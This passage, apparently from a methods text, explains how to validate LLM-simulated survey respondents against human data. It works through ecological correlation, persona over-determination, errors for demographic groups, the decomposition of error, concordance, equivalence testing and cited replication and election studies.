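In the cup-charge example, the simulated and human averages correlated at 0.89 across the four groups, but individual answers correlated at only 0.26 across the eight people. Sociologists have known since 1950 that the two correlations can differ this much, and such a gap doesn't always mean the simulation is flawed.

### Ecological correlation

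Sociologists call a correlation between group averages an ecological correlation. In 1950 William Robinson showed how much it can differ from the correlation between individuals. He used illiteracy figures from the 1930 US census to calculate the same correlations across individuals, across the 48 states, and across nine large regions.

| Correlation of illiteracy with | Individuals | 48 states | 9 regions |
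|---|---|---|---|
| Being Black | 0.20 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Being born abroad | 0.12 | −0.53 | −0.62 |

Black Americans were more likely than others to be illiterate, but most could read, so race was a weak predictor of whether an individual was literate. The correlation across regions was much higher because averaging removes the variation between individuals. The regional correlation also reflects other differences between regions, such as the quality of their schools.

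In the second row, the correlation even changes sign. Immigrants were slightly more likely to be illiterate than people born in the United States, but they tended to settle in states where illiteracy was rare. Someone who saw only the state averages would conclude that immigrants were less likely to be illiterate than the native-born. This kind of mistake later became known as the ecological fallacy.

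A validation study correlates human answers with simulated ones. Even if the group averages have a correlation close to 1, the correlation across individuals could have almost any value.

### How much of the variance lies between groups

The variance of individual answers has two parts, one from differences between the groups' averages and one from differences between people in the same group. If *w_g* is the share of respondents in group *g*, and σ_g is the standard deviation of their answers, then

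$$\sigma^2_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{\sum_g w_g(\bar h_g-\bar h)^2}_{\text{between groups}}+\underbrace{\sum_g w_g\,\sigma_g^2}_{\text{within groups}}$$

Suppose four groups of equal size have average ratings of 3.4, 3.8, 4.2 and 4.6 on a scale from 1 to 7, and the variance of all the answers is 5. The averages differ from the overall average of 4 by −0.6, −0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. The mean of these squared differences is 0.2, so group membership explains 4% of the variance. The other 96% is variation among people in the same group, even though the highest and lowest groups are 1.2 points apart, or more than half a standard deviation.

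The formula that split a pooled correlation into parts between and within experiments also works for people in groups. If the simulated answers are unrelated to the differences between people in the same group, only the first part is left:

$$r_{\text{individual}}=r_{\text{group}}\sqrt{B_hB_s}$$

*B_h* is the share of human variance that lies between groups, here 0.04, and *B_s* is the same share for the simulated answers. (With groups of unequal size, *r_group* has to weight each group by its share of respondents.)

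If a simulator gives every person their group's exact average, such as 3.4 for everybody in the first group, its group-level correlation is 1. All its variance lies between groups, so *B_s* is 1 and the individual correlation is √0.04, or 0.2. No simulator that uses only group membership can achieve a higher individual correlation.

These answers don't look like a real survey, in which people in the same group disagree. If the simulator adds as much random variation as people show within groups, its group averages stay the same in a large sample, but *B_s* and the individual correlation both fall to 0.04. The typical error for an individual rises from 2.2 points to 3.1. Adding the variation would improve the match to the whole distribution of human answers but worsen the match to individuals.

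An individual correlation of 0.04 is low, but a second human survey would do no better. If a polling firm replaced every respondent with another person from the same group, the new answers would also correlate with the original ones at 0.04. Firms do this whenever they repeat a poll with new respondents, and nobody rejects the new poll for failing to reproduce individual answers.

*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), another version of the mega-study by Peng and colleagues, found an average correlation of about 0.20 between digital twins and their humans, over 164 outcomes from 19 preregistered studies. A twin is supposed to match its human better than a stranger would, but the simulator in the example gets about the same correlation from group averages alone, without the 500 answers in each twin's persona.

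### Answers that follow the persona too closely

A person's answer is partly typical of people with the same background and partly individual. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, measured how well simulated respondents match each part. They built personas for 14,000 participants in the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries. Each persona consisted of the participant's country, nine details such as age, education and health, and 21 personal values, such as how much the participant cares about nature or following rules. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini then answered 15 attitude questions as each participant, and the researchers compared these answers with the participant's real ones.

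To estimate the typical answer for each profile, they fitted a regression that predicts each person's answers from the same 31 facts, using only other participants' data. The regression explained 19.2% of the variance in human answers. The rest comes from everything the personas leave out, including personal history, mood and careless responding.

The table compares the possible sources of an answer. The figures for a stranger follow from the 19.2%, because two people with the same profile share only the predictable part of their answers.

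| Source of the answer | r with the typical answer for the profile | r with the matched person's answer |
|---|---|---|
| The matched person | 0.436 | 1 |
| A stranger with the same profile | 0.436 | about 0.19 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.549 | 0.259 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.586 | 0.279 |
| The regression | 1 | 0.436 |

Both models followed the typical answer more closely than real people do, but people are an easy benchmark to beat because most of a real person's answer has nothing to do with the profile. The regression is a harder benchmark, and it predicted individuals much better than either language model did, though it had the advantage of being fitted to thousands of other people's answers to the same questions.

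The models' individual accuracy also comes almost entirely from the predictable part. If a model's answers had only that part in common with the matched person's, its individual correlation would be the product of two figures in the table, which is 0.26 for Gemini (0.586 × 0.436) and 0.24 for GPT-5-mini (0.549 × 0.436). The observed correlations are only about 0.02 higher.

Suchecki and Florès call the underlying problem over-determination. The persona's 31 facts explained about 70% of the variance in the models' answers, but only 19.2% in people's. Inconsistent human answers can't account for this gap. Even if half the variance in people's answers were momentary noise, the same facts would explain only 38% of the rest.

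The excess often comes from one fact about the person that resembles the question. On the question about personal responsibility for climate change, how much the person cares about nature accounted for 54% of the predictable variation in Gemini's answers and 62% in GPT-5-mini's, but 25% in people's. For people, the country they lived in mattered more. On whether children should learn obedience, the personas alone produced about a fifth more variance in each model's answers than there was across all the human answers.

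Running a persona repeatedly doesn't reproduce the differences between people who share a profile. Suchecki and Florès had GPT-5-mini answer three times for each of 1,000 personas. The variance between runs was only 12% of the human variance that the personas leave unexplained. It was also random, whereas much of the difference between two people with the same profile persists over time.

Simulated answers were usually closer to the typical answer than real ones only after a correction. Each model's answers were too high or too low, depending on the question, by an average of about half a standard deviation. Before the researchers corrected for this, the models were closer to the typical answer than the matched person in only 36% of cases. Afterwards, Gemini was closer in 57% of cases and GPT-5-mini in 62%. But the correction uses the human average for each question, which someone simulating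 a new survey doesn't have.

Larger models may do better than these two. The prompts were also in English for all 28 countries and, oddly, told the model to play "a consumer". Still, the result agrees with other work on the same survey. Suchecki and Florès cite a 2026 study by C. Wang in which adding the person's country to the prompt raised the median correlation across country averages from −0.03 to 0.52. Individual accuracy was negligible with or without the country, and it was unrelated to how well the simulation matched the averages.

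### Errors in demographic groups

If a persona determines answers too strongly, the simulation should also exaggerate differences between demographic groups. When the Pew Research Center tested whether digital twins could reproduce the results of high-quality opinion polls, the simulated respondents tended to do this, and they made some answers look nearly universal (Smith, 2026, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*). The errors were especially large for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults, according to Smith's main report. Having the model reason for longer didn't help much, as simulated answers matched people's about equally often at low, medium and high reasoning settings (Pew, cited in Suchecki and Florès).

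Pew polls real people and considers that essential to measuring public opinion. Verasight has a more direct commercial interest, because it sells surveys of human respondents. It has published several similar tests. One of them, *Your Polls On ChatGPT* (Morris, 2025), compared several language models with human survey data. The average error for the whole sample ranged from 4 to 23 percentage points, depending on the model, and Morris reports an average error of 8 points for demographic groups. Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* later described the same test as having an overall error within 4 points, but an average error of 10 points for groups and up to 30 for the smallest ones.

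Some of the error in the smallest groups probably comes from the human data. If a poll includes only 30 people from a group that is evenly split, the poll's percentage will be off by about 7 points on average, so even a perfect simulator would seem to miss by that much. This can't explain large errors for Democrats or Republicans, who number in the hundreds in a typical national poll.

Those errors were large in Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, which also tested a simulator called THESEUS:

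| Group | Average error in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.6 |
| Democrats | 13.8 |
| Republicans | 11.7 |
| Independents | 10.4 |

The overall error is smaller than the error for any party because the errors partly cancel. If the simulation had erred in the same direction for all three parties on every question, the overall error would have been at least 10.4 points, so on some questions it must have been too high for some parties and too low for others. Increasing the number of simulated respondents from 500 to 5,000 lowered the error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points.

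Verasight found that the model pulled every group towards an even split, the opposite of the exaggeration Pew reported. The same model can do both. In the European study, Gemini roughly doubled the differences between profiles on whether most people can be trusted, but shrank them to less than a third of their actual size on interest in politics.

### Why exaggerated differences can leave r high

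Either kind of error can leave the group-level correlation unchanged. The invented percentages below show support for the charge on disposable cups in three equal-sized groups, among people and in two simulations.

| Group | Humans | Exaggerated simulation | Flattened simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 70% | 95% | 55% |
| Independents | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Republicans | 30% | 5% | 45% |
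| Everyone | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Average error for a group | | 16.7 points | 10 points |
| r over the three groups | | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The group averages in both simulations correlate perfectly with the human data, and both simulations get the overall percentage exactly right. But a campaign that relied on the exaggerated simulation would give up on Republicans, even though three in ten of them support the charge. A campaign that relied on the flattened one would treat the parties almost alike. A researcher can see both errors by printing the simulated and human percentages for each group side by side.

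### When party alone produces the ordering

Even a correlation across many demographic groups may depend on a single line of the persona. Suppose a model gives every Democrat a 6 and every Republican a 2 on the cup charge, whatever else the persona contains. If Democrats make up 70% of city residents, 50% of suburban residents and 30% of rural residents, and everyone else is Republican, the simulated averages are 4.8, 4.0 and 3.2. Human averages of 4.6, 4.1 and 3.3 would correlate with these at 0.99, even though where people live had no effect on the simulated answers.

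The same thing can happen with age, education and race, because party support differs between those groups too. The averages for a dozen demographic groups may then be a dozen measurements of one thing, the share of Democrats in each group. Political ideology can have the same effect. Suchecki and Florès describe a 2026 study by Sen and colleagues that simulated votes in the 2024 US election. Including attitudes such as party identification and ideology in the persona affected performance more strongly and consistently than any other design choice.

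One way to test for this is to compare groups within the same party, such as urban and rural Democrats. In the example, the simulation gives both groups a 6, so any difference between them in the human data would reveal the problem. Groups that combine traits usually associated with different political views, such as Black Republicans, are especially informative if the survey includes enough of them.

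Researchers can also rerun the simulation with personas that contain only the party. If r is just as high, the rest of the persona added nothing to the ordering of the groups. The simulation may still predict the averages well for partisan questions, but a city that already knows each party's average answer could get the same predictions without a language model by weighting those answers by each party's share of the group.

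### Groups that seem closest to the model

Some researchers ask which group a model's answers resemble most, often to find out whose opinions the model represents. In 2024 Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo, Moritz Hardt and Celestine Mendler-Dünner showed in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* how this comparison can mislead. They gave dozens of models multiple-choice questions from the American Community Survey, a large survey by the US Census Bureau. The models' answers depended heavily on the order and labels of the options. When the researchers randomised the order to correct for this, many models picked all the options about equally often. The models then seemed closest to whichever demographic groups had the most evenly spread answers, regardless of their training data.

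Suppose a model answers a question with four options by picking each one 25% of the time. If the percentages in one group of people are 40, 30, 20 and 10, the model is off by an average of 10 percentage points per option. If the percentages in another group are 70, 20, 7 and 3, it is off by an average of 22.5. The model seems to represent the first group better, even though it only picks at random.

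Models in 2024 were weaker, and the two in the European study had the opposite tendency. On an average question, these two models' most common answer made up about 46% of their answers, compared with 30% for people. Asked about interest in politics, GPT-5-mini answered "quite interested" for 89% of personas and Gemini for 80%, but only a third of people chose it. A fifth of people said they were not at all interested, but hardly any simulated respondents did. A simulation like this will seem to match politically engaged groups well simply because those groups favour the answer it gives for nearly everyone.

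To guard against both mistakes, researchers can calculate how close each group's answers are to random answers and to one fixed answer for everybody. If the simulation and one of these baselines both seem closest to the same group, the simulation's closeness is no evidence that the persona made the answers more accurate. Researchers should also randomise the order of the options, which Suchecki and Florès did not do.

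### Checking the overall average against the groups

One check needs no human data. If every respondent belongs to exactly one group, the overall average is the groups' averages weighted by their shares of the population:

$$\bar s=\sum_g w_g\,\bar s_g,\qquad \sum_g w_g=1$$

The overall average is a weighted average of the group averages, so it must lie between the lowest and the highest of them. If a simulation puts support at 30% among Republicans, 45% among independents and 60% among Democrats, overall support can't be 65%.

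Researchers who average individual simulated answers will pass this check automatically, unless they have mislabelled a group or left some respondents out of one of the calculations. The check is more useful when they ask a model directly what percentage of a population would choose an answer, because the model then produces the overall and group figures separately, and they may not agree.

Knowing the groups' sizes makes the check much stricter. If the three groups are equally large, overall support must be 45%, so an estimate of 55% is also inconsistent, even though it lies between 30% and 60%. Different ways of dividing the population must also give the same total. If the estimates for men and women imply 52% support and the estimates for four age bands imply 47%, at least one set is wrong.

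However, the groups have to cover everybody. If the researcher has estimates only for Democrats and Republicans, independents could move the true overall figure outside the range. A simulation can also pass every version of this check and still be wrong, as both simulations of the cup charge do.

### When only the averages matter

A city that will show everybody the same message doesn't need correct predictions about individuals, and neither does a company choosing a product to launch or a pollster estimating national support for a law. For these purposes, a low individual correlation doesn't count against simulated respondents any more than it would against a new sample of people.

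Individual accuracy matters when someone acts on the predictions for each person, for example by sending each resident the message that works best on their digital twin. It also matters for studying differences between people with similar backgrounds. Suchecki and Florès conclude that researchers can use simulated respondents to compare broad segments of the population, but not as twins of individuals or to show how people within a segment differ.

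Individual accuracy can also affect averages when the personas leave out the trait that defines a group. Suppose the city mostly cares about people who buy a takeaway coffee every day, and these people rate the charge 2 points lower than other residents do. If the personas contain only age, sex, income and party, the simulation can reproduce this gap only to the extent that daily coffee buyers differ from other residents in those four respects. If they are slightly younger and richer, the simulated gap might be a few tenths of a point. The city would then get the wrong answer about the people who will pay the charge most often, even if the simulation matched the average for every age group, income group and party.

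## Checking the size of effects

A simulation can rank messages correctly and still be far off on the size of their effects. Suppose four messages raise people's support for a climate policy by 0.5, 0.8, 1.1 and 1.4 points on a 100-point scale, and raise simulated respondents' support by 8, 10, 12 and 14 points. The correlation is exactly 1 because the four pairs lie on a rising straight line. But the typical gap between the simulated and human changes, measured by the RMSE, is 10.2 points.

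The table compares this simulation with two others. The last column gives Lin's concordance coefficient, which is similar to r but also depends on how closely the simulated and human averages match in level and spread.

| Simulation | Simulated changes | r | RMSE | Concordance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exaggerated | 8, 10, 12, 14 | 1 | 10.2 | 0.014 |
| Reversed | 1.4, 1.1, 0.8, 0.5 | −1 | 0.67 | −1 |
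| No change | 0, 0, 0, 0 | undefined | 1.01 | 0 |

The reversed simulation is never off by more than 0.9 points, so it is better for deciding whether any of these messages is worth paying for. The exaggerated one is more useful to someone who has already decided to use a message and only wants to pick the best.

### Splitting the error into three parts

The mean squared error (MSE), which is the square of the RMSE, has three parts:

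$$\text{MSE}=(\bar s-\bar h)^2+(S_s-S_h)^2+2S_sS_h(1-r)$$

*S_h* and *S_s* are the standard deviations of the human and simulated effects, calculated by dividing by the number of groups. *Breaking the Correlation Plateau* (2026), a paper about neural networks that predict numbers, gives a short proof. Each error is the gap between the two means plus the gap between the two deviations from those means. When the errors are squared and averaged, the cross term is zero because deviations from a mean add up to zero. This leaves the squared bias (the squared gap between the means) plus the average squared gap between the deviations. That average equals *S_s*² + *S_h*² − 2*S_sS_h*r, which rearranges into the last two parts of the formula.

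For the exaggerated simulation, the parts are:

| Part | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Squared bias | (11 − 0.95)² | 101.0 |
| Squared difference in spread | (2.236 − 0.335)² | 3.6 |
| Imperfect correlation | 2 × 2.236 × 0.335 × (1 − 1) | 0 |
| Mean squared error | | 104.6 |

Only the third part depends on r. Even if the simulation had reversed the order of the messages (14, 12, 10, 8), that part would have been 3.0, and the RMSE would have risen from 10.2 to 10.4. The correlation therefore reflects only a small part of the possible error in this example.

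The split also depends on whether researchers apply it to averages or to treatment effects. In the cup-charge example, the twins' four averages were one point too high overall, and their RMSE is 1.06, nearly all of it bias. The twins overrated the charge by a point in the control group too, so subtracting that group's average removes the bias. The RMSE over the three treatment effects is 0.41.

Sampling noise in the human data inflates the RMSE. If individual changes in support have a standard deviation of 10 points and 400 people see each message, each human average has a standard error of 0.5 points. Even a simulator that predicted the true averages exactly would have an RMSE of about 0.5. This is small compared with an error of 10 points, but it matters for the ranking. The human averages in the example are only 0.3 points apart, so their order, and therefore the perfect correlation, could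 easily be due to chance.

### The calibration slope

If a simulation exaggerates every effect by a similar factor, researchers can correct it by multiplying. The calibration slope is the factor that brings the simulated effects closest to the human ones:

$$b=\frac{\sum h_i s_i}{\sum s_i^2}$$

In the example, *b* is 44.8 / 504, or 0.089, and multiplying by it lowers the RMSE from 10.2 to 0.14. For GPT-4's predictions of survey experiments, the factor was 0.56, a much smaller correction.

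Some researchers instead fit a line with an intercept, which allows for a constant error as well as a proportional one. A line with a slope of 0.15 and an intercept of −0.7 fits the four messages perfectly. But if the simulation predicts a gain of 3 points for a fifth message, the first correction gives a gain of 0.3 and the second gives a loss of 0.25. Four messages are too few to show which correction is right.

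The data are enough to show that the simulation exaggerates effects. If each human average has a standard error of 0.5 points and the simulated averages have no noise, the 95% interval for the first slope runs from 0.05 to 0.13, far below 1. For the line with an intercept, the interval runs from −0.07 to 0.37, which also excludes 1 but includes zero, so the data don't establish that messages with larger simulated changes work better on people.

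Noise in the simulated effects biases the slope towards zero, so researchers should average many simulated answers before estimating it. Noise in the human effects makes the slope less certain without biasing it.

### Lin's concordance coefficient

Lawrence Lin proposed his coefficient in 1989 to measure whether two sets of measurements agree, and not only whether they rise and fall together:

$$\rho_c=\frac{2\,r\,S_hS_s}{S_h^2+S_s^2+(\bar s-\bar h)^2}$$

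The concordance coefficient equals 1 only if every simulated value equals the corresponding human value. A difference between the means or the spreads makes the denominator larger relative to the numerator, so the coefficient is never further from zero than r. In the example, it is 1.5 / 106.1, or 0.014. Some programs divide by *k* − 1 when they calculate variances, which doesn't change r but raises the concordance coefficient in this example to 0.019.

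A low value can mean that the level, the spread or the order is wrong, and the coefficient alone doesn't show which. The coefficient also depends on how much the human effects differ. The reversed simulation's errors are all under a point, but it scores −1, the lowest possible value, because the human effects are also within a point of each other. With four groups, a high value can be due to chance, as a high r can, because the coefficient equals r whenever a simulation happens to match the human mean and spread.

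### Bland–Altman plots

Medical researchers face the same problem when they compare two instruments or two doctors. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that two raters' scores can correlate almost perfectly even when the raters agree poorly. In one of its examples, the rank correlation is 0.94 even though one rater gives higher scores than the other at the low end of the scale and lower scores at the high end. That pattern is hard to see in an ordinary scatterplot but obvious in a Bland–Altman plot.

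Each point in a Bland–Altman plot represents one group. Its height is the difference between the simulated and human values, and its horizontal position is their average. Researchers usually add lines at the mean difference and at the limits of agreement, which are 1.96 standard deviations of the differences above and below the mean difference. About 95% of differences should fall between the limits if they follow a normal distribution and don't grow or shrink as the average increases. *Statistical Methods Used to Test for Agreement of Medical Instruments*, a systematic review, found that 85% of the studies it covered used the Bland–Altman method.

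In the example, the differences are 7.5, 9.2, 10.9 and 12.6, so the mean difference is 10.05 and the limits are 5.7 and 14.4. The points also climb steeply from left to right. *The correlation between baseline score and post-intervention score* explains that such a trend appears whenever the two sets of values have different variances. Here the trend shows that the simulation exaggerates the differences between messages as well as the overall change. It also means that the limits aren't valid for all sizes of effect.

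A plot of four points is useful because it shows every error, but the limits are too narrow to use as a prediction. Even without the trend, a range with a 95% chance of containing a fifth message's difference would extend 3.56 standard deviations either side of the mean, from about 2 to 18 points.

### Testing one effect at a time

Researchers can also compare each simulated effect with its human counterpart directly, without a correlation. If the two samples are independent, the test statistic is the difference divided by its standard error:

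$$z=\frac{s-h}{\sqrt{SE_s^2+SE_h^2}}$$

For the first message in the example, the human and simulated changes differ by 7.5 points. With standard errors of 0.5 for the human change and 0.1 for the simulated one, *z* is about 15, far beyond the 1.96 threshold for significance at the 5% level. This test works as well with one group as with a hundred, because its precision depends on the number of respondents. A study with four groups and more than a thousand people can therefore estimate the size of each effect precisely even when its estimate of the correlation is very imprecise.

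Testing whether the simulated effect differs significantly from the human one can provide evidence that the simulation is wrong, but not that it is right. Suppose a small study finds a human effect of 2 points with a standard error of 2, and the simulation predicts 5. The difference isn't significant (p = 0.13), but its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.9 to 6.9, so the simulation could be overestimating the effect by almost 7 points. Counting non-significant differences as agreement also makes simulations look more accurate when the human study has fewer participants, because small samples make real differences harder to detect.

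Large studies have the opposite problem. No simulation is exactly right, so with enough respondents even a trivial error becomes statistically significant. Users need to know whether the error is small enough to ignore, and an equivalence test checks this directly.

The researcher first sets a margin, the largest acceptable error, and then runs two one-sided tests. One checks whether the data rule out an error above the margin, and the other checks whether they rule out an error below the negative of the margin. If both tests are significant at the 5% level, the simulated and human effects are equivalent within the margin. It is easier to check whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin, which gives the same result. The table applies a margin of 1 point to four possible results.

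| Difference | Standard error | 90% interval | Significantly different from zero? | Equivalent within 1 point? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 2.0 | −0.3 to 6.3 | No | Not shown |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.2 to 0.8 | No | Yes |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.3 to 0.9 | Yes | Yes |
| 7.5 | 0.5 | 6.7 to 8.3 | Yes | No |

The first two differences are both non-significant, but only the second is evidence of agreement. In the third row, the simulation has a measurable error, but the researcher had already decided that an error of that size was too small to matter.

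Researchers need to choose the margin before they see the results, or they can widen it until the simulation passes. The margin also needs to suit the size of the effects they expect. A margin of 2 points would be useless for the four climate messages, because a simulation that predicted no change for any of them would be off by at most 1.4 points and would still pass.

Narrow margins require many people. If changes have a standard deviation of 10 points and the simulation is exactly right, an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 1 point requires about 860 people per message. A margin of half a point requires about 3,400. If the effect is a difference from a control group, each group has to be twice as large. Showing equivalence for all four messages is harder. If each test has an 80% chance of passing and the results are independent, the chance of passing all four is 41%.

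### When answers vary too little

Simulated answers often vary less than human ones, and this alone inflates standardised effects, as it did in the cup-charge example. It can also make a non-significant result significant. Take a difference of 0.3 points on a seven-point scale:

| | Difference | Standard deviation | Cohen's *d* | p with 100 respondents per condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
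| Simulation | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.60 | below 0.001 |

The raw difference in the simulation is the same as in the human data, but the standardised effect (*d*) is 2.4 times too large, and a result that isn't significant among people is highly significant in the simulation. Generating more simulated respondents leaves *d* at about 0.6 but makes the p-value smaller.

A standardised effect can therefore be too large because the raw difference is too large, because the answers vary too little, or both. The two factors multiply:

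$$\frac{d_{\text{simulated}}}{d_{\text{human}}}=\frac{\text{simulated difference}}{\text{human difference}}\times\frac{\text{human SD}}{\text{simulated SD}}$$

Researchers can tell whether an exaggerated effect comes from too little spread in the simulated answers or from raw differences that are too large. They can report the raw differences, or divide both the simulated and human differences by the human standard deviation. If only the spread is wrong, this removes the exaggeration completely. It wouldn't have fixed the exaggeration in the four-strategy study, because the agents' raw changes were already several times too large.

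More varied personas can increase the spread of answers. In a pilot reported in *Human vs. Large Language Model-Based Sampling*, Wong and Maier gave models distinct personas with demographic and psychological traits, and the variance of answers was 2.4 times as large as without personas. If the differences between conditions stayed the same, that would reduce standardised effects by about a third.

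### Replicating 156 experiments

*Can AI Replace Human Subjects?* (Cui, Li and Zhou, 2024) is the largest attempt to replicate psychology experiments with simulated participants, and statistical significance was one of its main measures. The first version tested only GPT-4, on 154 experiments from leading social science journals. The final version, in *Nature Computational Science*, covers 156 experiments from psychology and management and adds Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. All were scenario experiments, in which participants read about an imaginary situation and say how they would respond.

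Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua pioneers a paradigm in AI-driven social sciences study* reports that the simulations reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects, depending on the model. But when the human experiments had found no significant effect, the models produced a significant one in 68% to 83% of cases. All three models also produced larger effects than the original experiments.

In the first version's results, GPT-4 reproduced 76.0% of the main effects that the original studies had found, but it also produced significant effects for 71.6% of the results they had reported as null. A significant simulated effect is therefore weak evidence that people would show the same effect. Some of the human nulls may be real effects that the original studies were too small to detect, but this would have to be true of most of them for GPT-4 to have performed well.

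The sizes of the effects matched much less often than their directions. Only 19.4% of GPT-4's confidence intervals contained the original effect, and most of its effects were above the upper bound of the original study's interval. Published effects tend to be too large because journals favour significant results, so GPT-4 probably exaggerates the true effects even more. Hullman and colleagues put the correlation between simulated and human effects in this study at roughly 0.5.

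Li Ning, who led the team, gave Tsinghua University both of the explanations in the formula above: the models' responses differ more between conditions and less within them. Li said this happens because people get distracted, which makes human experiments noisy, whereas repeated calls to a model are answered by essentially the same participant. The team had also added explanations to the materials and highlighted information that the models might miss. This may have made the simulated participants more attentive than real ones, which could strengthen the effects of the experimental material.

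In a pilot, Wong and Maier found the same weakness with null results, using studies that Many Labs 2, a large project, had repeated with new human participants. Simulations with personas agreed with Many Labs 2 on 55.6% of the studies that had replicated but only 14.3% of those that had not. These percentages are consistent with 5 of 9 and 1 of 7 studies, a total of just 16, so they are weak confirmation.

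### Effects in conjoint experiments

*Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (Hung, Midha et al., 2026) tested correlation, direction and size side by side by simulating six published conjoint studies, in which people repeatedly choose between two profiles with randomly varied features. In one study, participants chose which of two would-be immigrants to admit, given details such as their profession, language skills and country of origin. A feature's effect is the average change it makes to the probability that people choose a profile.

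The researchers gave each simulated participant the demographic details of a real one and showed it the same profiles. They then compared the simulated and human effects in four ways:

| Measure | Threshold for passing | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson's r | lower end of the 95% interval above 0.7 | very high in two studies, weak in some others |
| Share of effects in the right direction | above 70% | usually passed or came close |
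| RMSE | below 0.05 | frequently failed |
| Share of simulated effects inside the human 95% interval | above 70% | rarely passed |

The study on international climate agreements had some of the highest correlations and the best agreement on direction, but its simulated effects differed greatly in size from the human effects.

The threshold for RMSE was lenient. Hung and colleagues set it at 0.05, or 5 percentage points, because that is the median effect in 15 highly cited conjoint experiments. In a study whose effects were all smaller than that, a simulation that predicted no effects would pass. The last measure is harder to interpret because it depends on the size of the human study. A perfect, noise-free simulator should have 95% of its effects inside the human intervals, and a second human study of the same size should have about 83%. But when the human sample is very large, the intervals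 are so narrow that even slightly wrong estimates fall outside them.

In another of the study's tests, a simulation passed if the combinations of features it chose didn't differ significantly from those people chose. Hung and colleagues warn that passing isn't evidence of equivalence, because in 12 of the 13 experimental set-ups most combinations appeared only a few times, so the test had little power. The exception was the climate study, which had about 12 observations per combination, and every model failed the test there.

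Hung and colleagues used GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two versions of Llama, partly because of their low cost, so stronger models might do better. But all six studies were published before the models were trained, so the researchers consider their results an upper limit on how well these models would do with new experiments.

### Fourteen Senate races

An election tests whether a simulation gets the actual number right, and no model can have seen the result in advance. In Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, the researchers wrote 1,000 personas for each of 14 states with competitive races and had GPT-6-sol, an OpenAI model, estimate how likely each persona was to vote for each candidate. They froze the forecasts five weeks before the election and later compared both the forecasts and the polling averages from the day of the freeze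 with preliminary returns.

| | Simulation | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| RMSE of the margin between the parties | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average error towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| RMSE after subtracting the average error | 6.0 points | 5.1 points |
| Correct winners | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

The third row follows from the error formula. Bias accounts for about two thirds of the gap between the two mean squared errors, so the simulation did worse mainly because it leaned further towards Republicans everywhere. It was only slightly worse at distinguishing between states.

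Some of that bias may reflect voters who changed their minds in the last five weeks. This is unlikely to explain all of it, because even the final polling averages underestimated Democrats in several important races (Stevenson, 2026, *Biggest polling misses of the 2026 midterm elections*). In South Carolina's Senate race, the final average had the wrong candidate ahead. The personas may also have contributed, since the researchers had matched them to the results of the 2024 election, which Republicans won.

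Verasight's business is surveying real people, so this result is in its commercial interest. The result also comes from only one election, in which a national swing can move all 14 errors together. It doesn't establish that polls would beat this simulation by a similar margin in the next election.

The researchers also compared the simulated results for demographic groups with the CNN Voter Poll. The simulated and human figures correlated at 0.79, but the simulated differences between groups were too small. A campaign could have used the simulation to learn which groups leaned Democratic, but not by how much. The errors were largest for young people, independents and those who hadn't voted in 2024.

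### When a ranking is enough

Many researchers would reply that they don't need sizes from the simulation. If they only want to decide which messages to test on people, a simulation that exaggerates every effect tenfold is as useful as an accurate one, as long as it ranks the messages correctly. The human experiment will then measure the sizes. Hullman and colleagues call this approach simulate-then-validate, and Li likewise suggests running trial experiments with AI before involving people.

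This is a good defence, but it holds only for rankings within one outcome. In the four-strategy study, the agents built from real profiles exaggerated the change in policy support by a factor of about 4 and in sustainable consumption by a factor of about 8. Someone using these agents to decide which outcome a campaign could most easily influence would have been strongly biased towards consumption.

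A ranking also doesn't show whether the best message works. If the four human changes had been −1.5, −1.2, −0.9 and −0.6, they would still correlate perfectly with simulated gains of 8, 10, 12 and 14. The top-ranked message would then be the least harmful, and the right choice would be to use none of them.

Researchers also need an estimate of the effect's size to plan the human experiment. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 10 points, they would need about 13 people per condition for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 11 points, the average simulated change. For the same chance of detecting the average human change of 0.95 points, they would need about 1,700 per condition. With only 13, they would almost certainly miss an effect that small and might discard a message that works.

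## Comparing whole distributions and the relations between answers

Suppose 10% of people answer 1 to a question on a five-point scale, 20% answer 2, 40% answer 3, 20% answer 4 and 10% answer 5. A model answers 3 for every persona. Both averages are 3, so comparing them reveals no error. But the variance is 1.2 for the human answers and 0 for the model's. If the question were about the charge on disposable cups, a city relying on the model would conclude that nobody felt strongly about it.

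### Four distances

Total variation distance is the share of simulated answers that would have to change for the two distributions to match. In the example it is 0.6, because 60% of the model's 3s would have to become other answers. With *p_j* and *q_j* as the shares of people and simulated respondents who give answer *j*, it is

$$TV=\tfrac12\sum_j|p_j-q_j|$$

Wasserstein distance, also called earth mover's distance, takes into account how far the answers would have to move. In the example, 40% of the answers would have to move by one point and 20% by two points, which makes an average of 0.8 points. It is easiest to calculate from *P_j* and *Q_j*, the shares of answers at or below *j*. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic uses the same shares but keeps only the largest gap:

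$$W=\sum_{j}|P_j-Q_j|,\qquad KS=\max_j|P_j-Q_j|$$

Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how much a single answer reveals, on average, about which of the two samples it came from. It runs from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything) when the logarithms have base 2. With *m_j* as the average of *p_j* and *q_j*, the formula is

$$JSD=\tfrac12\sum_j p_j\log_2\frac{p_j}{m_j}+\tfrac12\sum_j q_j\log_2\frac{q_j}{m_j}$$

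The table compares the human answers with three simulations. The second and third match the human answers except for the 10% who answered 1.

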